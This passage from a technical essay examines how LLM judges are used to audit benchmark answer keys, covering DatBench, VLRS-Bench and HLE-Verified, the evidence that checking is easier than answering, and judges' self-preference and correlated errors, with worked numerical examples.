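| 250 | 225 | 195 | 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 330 | 44% |

All three rows fit the published figures. In the last row, nearly four-fifths of the removed items are sound. A human review of a random sample of the removed items would show which is closest to the truth.

The judge did not check the roughly 450,000 items on which at least one model matched the key, and some of those keys could be wrong too. Suppose a key is wrong, and each of the 27 models independently has a 5% chance of giving the same wrong answer. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, so the judge would miss about three-quarters of such errors. Adding more models would increase that share, because any of them might match the wrong key.

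Joshi and colleagues describe the remaining benchmark as "strictly noise-free", which is too strong. GPT-5.2's verdicts also determine which hard questions stay. The smaller version of *DatBench* reserves up to 20% of its places for questions that all 27 models failed and GPT-5.2 approved. If GPT-5.2 missed an error in one of these, the benchmark will penalise any model that answers the question correctly.

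### Experts who review what the judges keep

*VLRS-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the other side of the judges' decisions. The benchmark tests reasoning about satellite and aerial images, such as explaining why a settlement developed where it did or predicting how an area will change. GPT-5-chat wrote more than 6,500 questions and answers from the images and extra information such as elevation data and expert-drawn land-use maps.

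An automated filter removed items that were unclear, ambiguous or unrelated to the image. For each remaining item, a model wrote a justification of its design, and a panel of other models checked it for logical and factual errors. These steps left 2,694 items. Nine experts with doctoral-level training in remote sensing reviewed all of them and removed 694, or 26%, leaving exactly 2,000.

That figure is not the share of kept items with wrong keys, because the experts also judged whether each question was relevant to their profession, whether its logic was rigorous and whether the answer depended on the image. The published total doesn't separate these reasons. The 694 could include correct but trivial questions, and the round final number suggests the builders may have been aiming for a particular size.

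Even so, a quarter of the items is a lot to remove after several models have approved them. The justifications may be part of the reason, since a model had argued for every item, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges often accept a wrong answer when the solution beside it is convincing. The judges may also have shared some misconceptions with the language model that wrote the answers.

The experts did not review the more than 3,800 items that the models rejected. Their review therefore gives some idea of the faults the models missed, but doesn't show how many sound items the models discarded. To estimate both, a benchmark builder needs experts to review samples of kept and rejected items.

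### Experts who check the flags

In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, experts traced nearly two-thirds of a strong model's apparent errors to faults in the question or the key. We can't assume the same share for *DatBench*, because a strong model's failures are more likely than small models' failures to come from faulty items.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged suspect items with statistics instead of a judge. They assumed that if a model's total score summarises its ability, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should do better on each item. A wrong key can reverse this pattern, because strong models give the true answer and get no credit, while some weaker ones happen to match the key.

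For example, 100 models might answer two questions as follows:

| | Match the wrong key on the faulty question | Do not match it |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the sound question | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong on the sound question | 20 | 20 |

Of the models that got the sound question right, 17% matched the wrong key, compared with 50% of the others. The covariance between the two results is the product of the shares on one diagonal minus the product of the shares on the other:

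0.10 × 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.20 = −0.08

A negative correlation between two questions means that success on one tends to go with failure on the other. Truong and colleagues measured how strongly each question correlated with all the others, using a correlation designed for right-or-wrong results, and flagged the questions with the most suspicious values.

They applied this method to nine benchmarks, with answers from 40 to 91 models on each, and sent 50 flagged items per benchmark to reviewers, who included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. The reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%) on one benchmark and in fewer on each of the others.

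The confirmed faults included wrong keys, ambiguous questions and grading errors. In GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Some wrong keys would have been hard to spot from the text alone. One question in a Thai exam asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the software that read the original page had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three, so no option was correct.

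If a benchmark tests several unrelated skills, a sound item may correlate badly with the rest. The method also can't assess items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because the results don't vary. This rules out the items that Joshi and colleagues sent to their judge, which every model had failed. Truong and colleagues found that using more models, from more organisations, made the flags more accurate. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

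In another test, a judge model, OpenAI's o1, served as the first reviewer. It received the first 100 questions from GSM8K, each with its answer key and several model responses, and had to decide whether each item was valid, classify any fault and explain its decision. Human reviewers found about 30 faulty items, of which about 28 had grading errors and only one had a wrong key.

Truong and colleagues report that o1 identified faulty items with 98% precision. This can't be precision in the usual sense, because there were only about 30 faulty items. If o1 had found all 30 and wrongly flagged one sound item, its precision would have been 30/31, or 97%. The 98% may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. The test does show that o1 could recognise equivalent answers that a simple grader had rejected, but it included only one wrong key, which is too few to show whether o1 could find wrong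 keys.

### Looking at every disagreement

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used a much broader rule for choosing which items to inspect. They had several leading models answer questions from 15 older benchmarks, and for nearly all of these benchmarks they inspected every item that at least one model answered differently from the key. This rule misses a faulty item only if every model agrees with the key, so they describe their error counts as a lower bound.

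They also expected the pattern of answers to help identify the fault. The models would often agree on a different answer if the key was wrong, but would tend to disagree with one another if the question was unclear. In the *DatBench* audit, GPT-5.2 did not see the 27 models' answers, so it could not use this pattern.

In the 14 text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions because they were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written. They corrected the keys of only 26 questions, so an audit that looked only for wrong keys would have missed most of the faults in these benchmarks. One corrected question describes 14 bags with an equal number of cookies and asks how many bags of cookies you have. Its key was 2, the number of cookies in each bag. A removed GSM8K question mentions ten stalls at the beginning and twenty at the end.

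The results differ widely on the remaining benchmark, VQA-v2, which is also part of *DatBench*. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of the 600 yes-or-no questions they reviewed (59%), while Joshi and colleagues removed 0.7% of the whole dataset. The 59% figure is high partly because the 600 questions came in pairs, and the reviewers removed both if either was ambiguous. But even if only one question in each removed pair was ambiguous, that would still be 29% of the sample.

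Part of the difference may come from Vendrow and colleagues' stricter standards. They wanted a single clear answer to each question, whereas VQA-v2 originally stored ten people's answers and could give credit for more than one. But the flagging rule must matter too. Only 1.1% of VQA-v2 was sent to GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 could have removed at most that share. It is very unlikely that all 27 models would get an ambiguous yes-or-no question wrong, since roughly half may choose the answer in the key.

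### Humanity's Last Exam

Checking every disagreement works for benchmarks that models have nearly solved. On a very hard benchmark, almost every item will have at least one model that fails it, so checking every disagreement would mean checking almost every item. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions and accepted a question for expert review only if leading models had failed it.

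Keeping only questions where the models' answers don't match the key tends to raise the share of wrong keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones but never match a wrong key. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34% before reviewers see any of the questions.

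Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited the whole benchmark with experts and models together. Outside experts first judged each question, its key and its worked solution. Several leading models also answered each question, with eight attempts each, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. A second group of experts considered both kinds of evidence and made the decision. The results were:

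| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

These totals combine evidence from the experts and the models, so they don't show what share of the models' flags the experts confirmed. They also don't mean that 46% of the keys were wrong, because in some of the repaired items the only fault was in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

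The change in model scores can be used to estimate roughly how many items had a faulty question or key. On text questions where the experts changed the question, the key or both, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. Its accuracy on all text questions rose by 10 points. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text questions. Most other models' scores give almost the same share.

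Zhai and colleagues treat the higher scores as evidence that the repairs are right. That is plausible, but the experts had seen the models' answers. If this led them to change a key to match a popular model answer, scores would rise whether or not the new key was correct. The experts made the final decision, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

The faults also differed in type from those in the older benchmarks. Among answers with a recorded fault, the most common problem in every subject was a wrong answer, ranging from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Bad questions were less common overall, but in physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers were uncertain whether the question was valid for about 67–77% of the items that failed the first stage. If specialists can't settle these questions, a judge that has to return true or false will give a false impression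 of certainty.

### Choices in designing an audit

The builder first has to decide which items to send for review. If models have nearly solved the benchmark, it makes sense to send every item that any strong model gets wrong. On a hard benchmark, that would be almost every item, so the builder has to prioritize. Good candidates are items on which several strong models from different companies agree on an answer that differs from the key. A model's confidence can also help. In the repaired part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 had often been confident in answers that didn't match the old keys, and its calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

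Checking only the items that every model fails is useful when the benchmark is too large for other methods, but it will leave many wrong keys in place. Using statistical flags takes little extra work if results from dozens of models already exist. Checking a random sample of the items that any rule did not flag will show what that rule misses.

The next choice is whether to show the judge the key from the start. Joshi and colleagues did, and they describe the key as "privileged information" for the judge, even though they were checking whether it was correct. Seeing the key makes some checks easier, but it can also lead the judge to look for reasons to agree with it or, with a prompt like theirs, to disagree.

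If the judge answers the question before it sees the key, the builder can compare two independent answers. Zhai and colleagues used models this way. A mismatch alone doesn't justify removing the item, because the models may be wrong. A model with a 10% chance of solving a sound question on each attempt will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. It is better to show the judge both answers afterwards, unlabeled, and ask it to find the mistake in one of them, so that a reviewer has a specific claim to check.

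The last choice is whether to remove or repair an item that appears to be faulty. Removal takes little work and needs no expert, but it discards any sound items that the judge wrongly flagged, and it can change what the benchmark measures. Repair is worthwhile for problems that take experts a long time to write, such as those in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026, it corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed only 5.

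A repair should preserve what the question is meant to test. Changing the cookie question's key from 2 to 14 makes the key correct, but the question's first sentence already states that answer. Asking how many cookies are in each bag would have kept the original key and the division. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams independently propose repairs and a third group choose or combine them. They left an item unrepaired if a repair would have changed its purpose.

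Sometimes the correction is open to dispute. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The experts changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. Someone who runs these systems might still defend the old answer, so it would have been safer to reword the question to specify whether it meant theory or practice.

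When nobody available can settle an item, the builder can refer it to a specialist. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain items, each labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Builders can leave such items out of the main score until someone qualified has decided, and a judge's one-sentence reason may help them find the right person.

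## The evidence cited for letting a model check labels

Joshi and colleagues expected GPT-5.2 to find errors even in *DatBench* questions that models cannot yet solve. They cite four works as suggesting that models are "significantly stronger verifiers than generators". Three of these report experiments, and the fourth is a survey. The experiments show that models can be useful checkers under certain conditions, but none tested a model auditing an answer key.

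### Fact checking with an open book

*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) compared how often models write true sentences with how well they check claims. Four models wrote short paragraphs about subjects in Wikipedia, and paid workers checked each sentence against Wikipedia. FLAN-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, was the least reliable writer. The workers could confirm only 10% of its sentences, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

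The researchers then had models judge claims from existing fact-checking datasets. For each claim, a search program supplied ten passages from Wikipedia, each about 100 words long. With these passages, FLAN-T5 was the best of the general models on most measures. This table gives its accuracy and ChatGPT's, with and without the passages:

| Dataset | FLAN-T5, with passages | FLAN-T5, without | ChatGPT, with passages | ChatGPT, without | Calling every claim true |
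|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 93.8% | 74.4% | 92.8% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| BoolQ-FV | 85.5% | 56.0% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| FM2 | 82.0% | 59.5% | 79.1% | 66.7% | 49.4% |

On FEVER, nearly half of FLAN-T5's lead over a baseline that calls every claim true came from the evidence passages. Without the passages, FLAN-T5 did worse than that baseline on BoolQ-FV. ChatGPT was the better checker on all three datasets when neither model had passages, so the surprising success of FLAN-T5, the worst writer, depended on them.

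The comparison between writing and checking was also uneven. The models could read relevant passages when checking but had to write from memory, and the paragraphs they wrote were about much more obscure subjects than the FEVER claims. A fair comparison would have let the models read the same passages while writing.

Guan and colleagues also tested the checkers on the sentences that the four models had written, again with passages. The published precision and recall imply these rates for sentences from the paragraphs:

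| Checker | Passes confirmed sentences | Passes other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 72% | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 57% |

The "other" sentences include some that the workers could neither confirm nor refute. GPT-3.5 was the most reliable writer in the study but the most lenient of these three checkers, so a model's ability to answer is a poor predictor of how strictly it will check answers.

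In another experiment, the researchers replaced the passages with a single misleading sentence that contradicted true claims and restated false ones. On FEVER, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell to 9.4% and ChatGPT's to 24.0%. Adding a passage with the correct evidence raised these only to 48.1% and 58.9%. A wrong key labelled "ground truth" is also misleading evidence, and a judge that followed it this often would miss most errors in the key. Newer models may be misled less often, and the *DatBench* prompt pushes the judge the other way by telling it that every model's answer disagreed with the key.

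There is still a reasonable argument for applying the open-book results to *DatBench*. When a question is about an image, the image contains the evidence, so the judge often doesn't need to remember anything, though it does need to see the relevant detail.

### Checking labels in images

In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave models an image and the position of a region, and asked them to name what was there. The models were then told whether the name was right and could try again. The test images had 488 labelled regions from ADE20k and 628 from COCO.

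In one version, the feedback came from the stored labels and was always right. Over five rounds, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 35.9% to 53.2% on ADE20k. This shows that the model could act on corrections, but it did no checking itself. When LLaVA-1.5 checked its own answers instead, its accuracy reached only 40.3%. The largest gain from self-checking for any model in this preprint was about 4.5 points.

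The published version, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2025), reports gains of up to 8.4 points from self-correction. It also finds that GPT-4V and GPT-4o made limited use of perfect feedback, even after several rounds.

The form of the check made a large difference. When told to review and refine its answers, GPT-4V fell from 40.4% to 23.0% accuracy on ADE20k over three rounds. The successful method used a separate yes-or-no question and an image cropped or marked to show the relevant object. For example, the model might see only one region of the image and have to say whether it contained a wall.

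Cropping makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from checking. The checker saw a close-up, while the answering model had to find the region in the whole image. The same model might have named more objects correctly if it had also seen the close-ups. The yes-or-no question was also looser than the original task. A close-up of a painting often includes some of the wall behind it, so a model could truthfully say that the image contains a wall even though "wall" is the wrong label. On their conference poster, Liao and colleagues present "Verification is easier than generation" as an idea behind the method, not as a result.

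Liao and colleagues give the accuracy of the yes-or-no checks in a supplement, and the preprint gives their F1 scores. With each model's naming accuracy, these figures determine both error rates. The table shows the results for cropped images from ADE20k. The last two columns are calculated here:

| Model | Names the object correctly | Checks correctly | Passes correct names | Passes wrong names |
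|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 64% | 81% | 45% |
| ViP-LLaVA | 36% | 58% | 82% | 56% |
| CogVLM | 16% | 57% | 92% | 50% |

All three models passed correct names much more often than wrong ones, so their checks are informative. But at these error rates, an audit of an answer key would miss about half of the wrong labels and remove 8% to 19% of the correct ones. The wrong names in this test were the models' own mistakes, which may be harder for them to reject than human errors in a key.

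Other research suggests that a model doesn't automatically benefit from looking at its answer again. In *Iterative Visual Thinking*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) had a model draw a box around an object that matched a description, then showed it the box and asked it to improve the answer. With simple prompting, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 48.7%.

### A shortage of good checkers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure how far a real verifier falls short of a perfect one, so a large gap in their results is evidence of weak checking.

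In their main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks, including the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. The researchers then compared ways of choosing one answer. Some used reward models, which are models trained to score responses. These are the results in a revised version from August 2026:

| How the final answer was chosen | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
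|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 43.1% | 68.2% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of verifiers | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The paper gives 66.9% as the average for self-verification, but the four benchmark scores it reports average 68.2%. By either figure, self-verification was no better than taking the first answer. The top-ranked reward model beat choosing the most common answer, which involves no checking, by only half a point.

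The perfect verifier's lead slightly overstates how far actual checking falls short, because some correct answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, which a careful verifier might reject.

Weaver did much better because it combined 33 reward models and judges. It turns their scores into pass or fail votes, discards the least useful verifiers and gives more weight to those it estimates are more accurate. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the data because it estimates each verifier's accuracy largely from how often the verifiers agree.

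To see why combining votes helps, suppose half the answers are correct, and a verifier passes 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An answer it passes has a 67% chance of being correct. If three such verifiers make independent errors and all pass the same answer, the odds double with each vote, from 1:1 to 8:1, and the chance rises to 89%. If they always make the same errors, the chance stays at 67%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier helped less, partly because the verifiers shared errors on hard questions.

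This is good evidence for using several different judges, but Joshi and colleagues used one. Choosing among 100 answers also differs from auditing a key, because Weaver only has to rank one correct answer above the wrong ones, whereas an auditor has to decide whether to keep a single stored answer. Weaver also had trouble on a set of very difficult mathematics problems for which Llama produced few correct answers. The items Joshi and colleagues sent to their judge were hard in a similar way, since all 27 models had failed them.

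### What the survey adds

The remaining citation, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), classifies verifiers by type, training method and what the training rewards. Test-time scaling means using more computing power while a model answers, for example by having it write many answers and choosing one.

The survey is a useful guide to ways of building a verifier, but citing it alongside the studies it covers does not add an independent result. It also does not focus on methods that simply prompt a language model to check its own answer, and it omits some related work in which verification was not a central concern. A specially trained verifier may do much better than a general model with a prompt, which is what GPT-5.2 was.

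### Newer tests of visual checking

ViVerBench tests something closer to the *DatBench* audit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, built this benchmark from 3,594 true-or-false questions about whether an image fits a description, answer or rule. Half of the correct verdicts are "true", so guessing would score 50%. Ten experts also answered the questions, in two groups so that nobody saw both versions of a paired item. The table shows the overall results and five of the 16 tasks:

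| Task | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 93.2% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Boxes drawn around objects | 96.1% | 83.1% | 87.5% |
| Charts | 92.8% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Counting | 91.8% | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| Mazes | 99.7% | 50.7% | 58.0% |
| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 70.6% | 87.6% | 79.9% |

The models beat people at checking formulas but scored close to chance on mazes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the nine advanced models in the main comparison. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers rechecked questions that people often got wrong and removed or revised some of them.

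Zhang and colleagues also scored the models more strictly, giving credit for a correct "false" verdict only if the model identified the actual error. GPT-5's overall score fell from 74.4% to 68.7%, and its score on mazes fell from 50.7% to 31.7%. If half of the maze items are false, GPT-5 gave the right verdict for the wrong reason on about 38% of the false ones. This matters to anyone who plans to repair benchmark items, since a judge can correctly flag an item but suggest the wrong correction.

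ViVerBench measures how well models check, but does not compare this with how well they answer the same questions, so it cannot show whether checking is easier than answering. The models tested are from 2025 and all older than GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's error rates could be lower.

In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the judge. Two Qwen2.5-VL models answered questions about images, and InternVL3 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters judged the answers. When the judge rejected an answer, the Qwen model tried again. Checking improved the final answers, and larger judges generally improved them more.

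This supports choosing a strong judge, but it does not show that the judge was better at checking than at answering, because a larger model is usually better at both. Final accuracy can also hide cases where the judge rejected a correct answer, because the Qwen model can give the same answer again and still be scored as correct.

In a second experiment, the smaller Qwen model judged its own answers. Its final accuracy on VQA, a set of questions about photographs, was 43.4% without checking. Across five checking prompts, accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%, and the best prompt varied by benchmark. Asking the model to write and answer its own checking questions first did not help reliably. On VQA, accuracy fell from 51.7% with one such question to 50.2% with three.

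Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the model correctly accepted or rejected its own answers. With ordinary self-checking, it was right 64.2% of the time on VQA and 82.9% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Accepting every first answer on ScienceQA would have done almost as well, because the model answered about 80% of those questions correctly on its first attempt. The researchers then trained the model to check its answers from five different perspectives and averaged the results, which raised the figures to 74.0% and 86.1%. *DatBench* did not train its judge for the audit and describes a single prompt.

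### Why knowing the answer may not help with an image

The *DatBench* judge could see the answer key. When a question asks for the solution to an equation, a judge can use the key by substituting its value into the equation, but when a question is about an image, how much the key helps depends on what made the question hard.

Among these studies, *Binary Verification for Zero Shot Vision* (2026) gives the clearest example of visual checking being much easier than answering. It reports that GPT-4o located objects correctly in 7–9% of cases when it answered directly, but in 65–72% with a method based on yes-or-no checks. GPT-4o could probably see the objects but had trouble writing their exact coordinates, which a yes-or-no question doesn't require.

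A key can also help the judge find the relevant part of an image. If the question asks what kind of shop is in a crowded street scene and the key is "pharmacy", the judge can search for that word or a green cross. But this works only if the judge can read the sign once it finds it.

Suppose instead that a road sign is so small or blurred that the judge can't tell whether the number is 30 or 80. Learning that the key is 30 doesn't make the first digit any clearer. The judge can accept the key, reject it or mark the sign as unreadable, but it still can't check whether the key is right.

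Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 such items and 50 of the keys are wrong. If the judge cannot read any of the signs and rejects 20% of the keys, it will remove about 10 items with wrong keys and 190 with right ones. Wrong keys make up 5% of the removed items, the same as in the whole benchmark, so removing items at random would work just as well. Asking the judge to be stricter or more lenient changes how many items it removes but not this share.

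A judge that can read some of the digits is more useful than one that can read none, but perhaps not useful enough. Most of these keys are right, so if the judge reads the digit correctly 75% of the time, roughly the accuracy of the best models on ViVerBench, about 86% of its disagreements with the keys will still be its own mistakes.

More reasoning may not fix this problem. Joshi and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions that had 10 billion parameters or fewer. The reasoning models were about 37% more accurate on mathematics but about 54% less accurate at reading text in photographs. They often produced long, unproductive answers when they could not see the details needed to answer.

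A judge that cannot see a detail might also guess it from what is usual. *DatBench* gives the example of a model that answered "white" when asked the colour of a toilet without seeing the photograph. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on photographs from which someone has removed an essential part of an object, and according to its title, the models often describe the missing part as visible. A judge that guessed this way could approve a wrong key whenever the key describes what one would expect to see, such as "white" for a blue toilet.

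Recent models still have trouble seeing some things that people recognise. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify targets by combining separate visual cues into a whole. GPT-5.5, GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.7-Plus scored between 18% and 30% on 60 items, while the human score, from only two people, was 67%. The models might have done better if they had only needed to confirm a target they were given.

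A builder can sometimes solve the problem by cropping and enlarging the relevant part of the original image, if the file contains details that the model lost because the whole image was too large or crowded. If the details are not in the file, the right verdict is that the question cannot be settled from the image. *DatBench* has a low-resolution flag for such cases, but a judge may also use it on a clear image that it failed to read. A person can tell which happened by looking at the full-size image.

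### Which parts of the claim hold up

The cited experiments support three narrower claims. Models can check facts well when they have good evidence, asking them a specific yes-or-no question about a close-up can help them correct visual labels, and many imperfect verifiers can choose answers well together.

The cited experiments do not establish that models are much better at checking than answering. Where the checker did much better, it usually had passages, a close-up or the votes of other models that the answering model did not have. Without such help, self-verification gave Llama no improvement on average, and simple self-review made GPT-4V worse.

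The experiments also do not show that a judge can find faulty keys in questions it cannot solve, which is what Joshi and colleagues needed. GPT-5.2 is stronger than the judges in these experiments and may be good at checking answer keys, but confirming that would require testing its verdicts on *DatBench* items.

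## Judges that favour answers like their own

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of similar models. Researchers often measure it by comparing pass rates or preferences, but a judge can pass more of its own answers for reasons other than bias.

### Why a judge might pass more of its own answers

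Suppose a model judges 100 of its own answers, 80 of which are correct, and 100 answers from another model, 60 of which are correct. It passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. It will pass 76 of its own answers and 62 of the other model's. It passes more of its own only because more of them are correct, so it is not biased toward them.

A judge can also make the same mistakes as another model. If it would answer 2.89 J/K to the nitrogen question itself, it is likely to mark that answer correct for any model. It is most likely to repeat its own mistakes, so it will tend to miss those most often.

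Finally, a judge may favour a way of writing, such as its own usual phrases or layout, whether or not the answer is right.

Researchers can separate these effects by using questions with known correct answers. They first compare pass rates for wrong answers only, which removes the advantage of being right more often. They then give the judge the same wrong answer in different models' words. A judge that shares the mistake will pass every version, while one that favours its own style will pass its own version more often.

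| What the researcher compares | Own answers are right more often | Judge shares the mistakes | Judge favours its own style |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | Passes more of its own | Passes more of its own | Passes more of its own |
| Wrong answers only | No difference | Passes more of its own | Passes more of its own |
| The same wrong answer in different words | No difference | No difference | Passes more of its own |

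Comparing wrong answers is fair only if both models' mistakes are equally easy to spot, which is often not the case.

### Results by model family

Lu and colleagues had 21 models judge their own answers, answers from models of other sizes in the same family, and answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall. However, they accepted as correct a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families.

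Favouritism may not explain all of this. When a stronger model judges its own answers, it also has to catch a stronger model's mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues found are harder to catch. When it judges answers from other families, the mistakes are much the same as those in the answers other judges check. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to equally strong judges from different families.

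Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were. They used a program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how close the lists were for each pair of models. They compared 24 pairs from the same family and 108 from different families. Judges passed more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Across families, the verifier gain was also smaller when the solutions were more similar. A second measure, based on the probability the judge assigned to the other model's text, gave the same result across families.

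Neither measure shows why the solutions were similar. Two models might use the same wording, method or false step, and only similar wording would be a matter of style.

The family labels are also imperfect. The four models labelled "DeepSeek" are Qwen models that the company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. A "DeepSeek" judge and a Qwen2.5 solver therefore count as belonging to different families, although they are related. This probably makes the advantage of judging across families look smaller than it is.

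A model can also judge its own work poorly without favouring it. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models already check their answers while solving. If so, the mistakes that remain are the ones this checking missed. A second check of the same kind will probably miss most of them too, while a model with different weaknesses has a better chance of catching them.

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training. After training, the models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from checking their own work. The models, especially Qwen3, gained more from checking other families' answers.

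### Judges that share mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves, including those from other companies. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. The models also answered the questions with the options shown, and the researchers used these answers to measure similarity and accuracy.

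Like kappa, the similarity measure corrects agreement for chance. Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each choose the right option on 70% of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

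All nine judges gave higher pass rates to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate when shown the answer options (51% compared with 41%). After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and pass rate was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and similarity mattered most for the smaller judges.

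The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges marked written answers. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. But their measure compares the answers models choose, not how they write, so the result is better evidence of shared mistakes than of a preference for style.

A judge can favour related models simply because they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. There was no writing to judge, so style could not affect the scores. Most weaker models still scored too high, particularly those from the same company as the judge, and stronger models scored too low.

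To see why, suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. It passes an answer when both models are right or when both give the same wrong answer:

| | Weaker model | Weaker relative | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Both right | 55 | 55 | 77 |
| Same wrong answer | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Passed by the judge | 64 | 67 | 81 |

The judge fails 13 of the stronger model's correct answers because it got those questions wrong itself.

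Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

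Wrong keys could explain part of why more accurate models seem to share more mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and two models make independent errors spread evenly over the options. If each model gives the true answer 90% of the time, the two will agree on about 78% of the questions where both are marked wrong. At 60% accuracy, they will agree on only 37%. The more accurate models agree more often because, when the key is wrong, they are more likely to both give the true answer, which is then scored as a shared mistake.

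### Preferences without a key

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response out of 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then had to choose between its own response and an equal one from another model. It saw each pair in both orders, and the choice counted only if the model chose its own response both times. For a baseline, the researchers repeated the test with two responses from other models, one of which they had designated as the target. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates:

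| Judge | Chooses its own response | Chooses the target response | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

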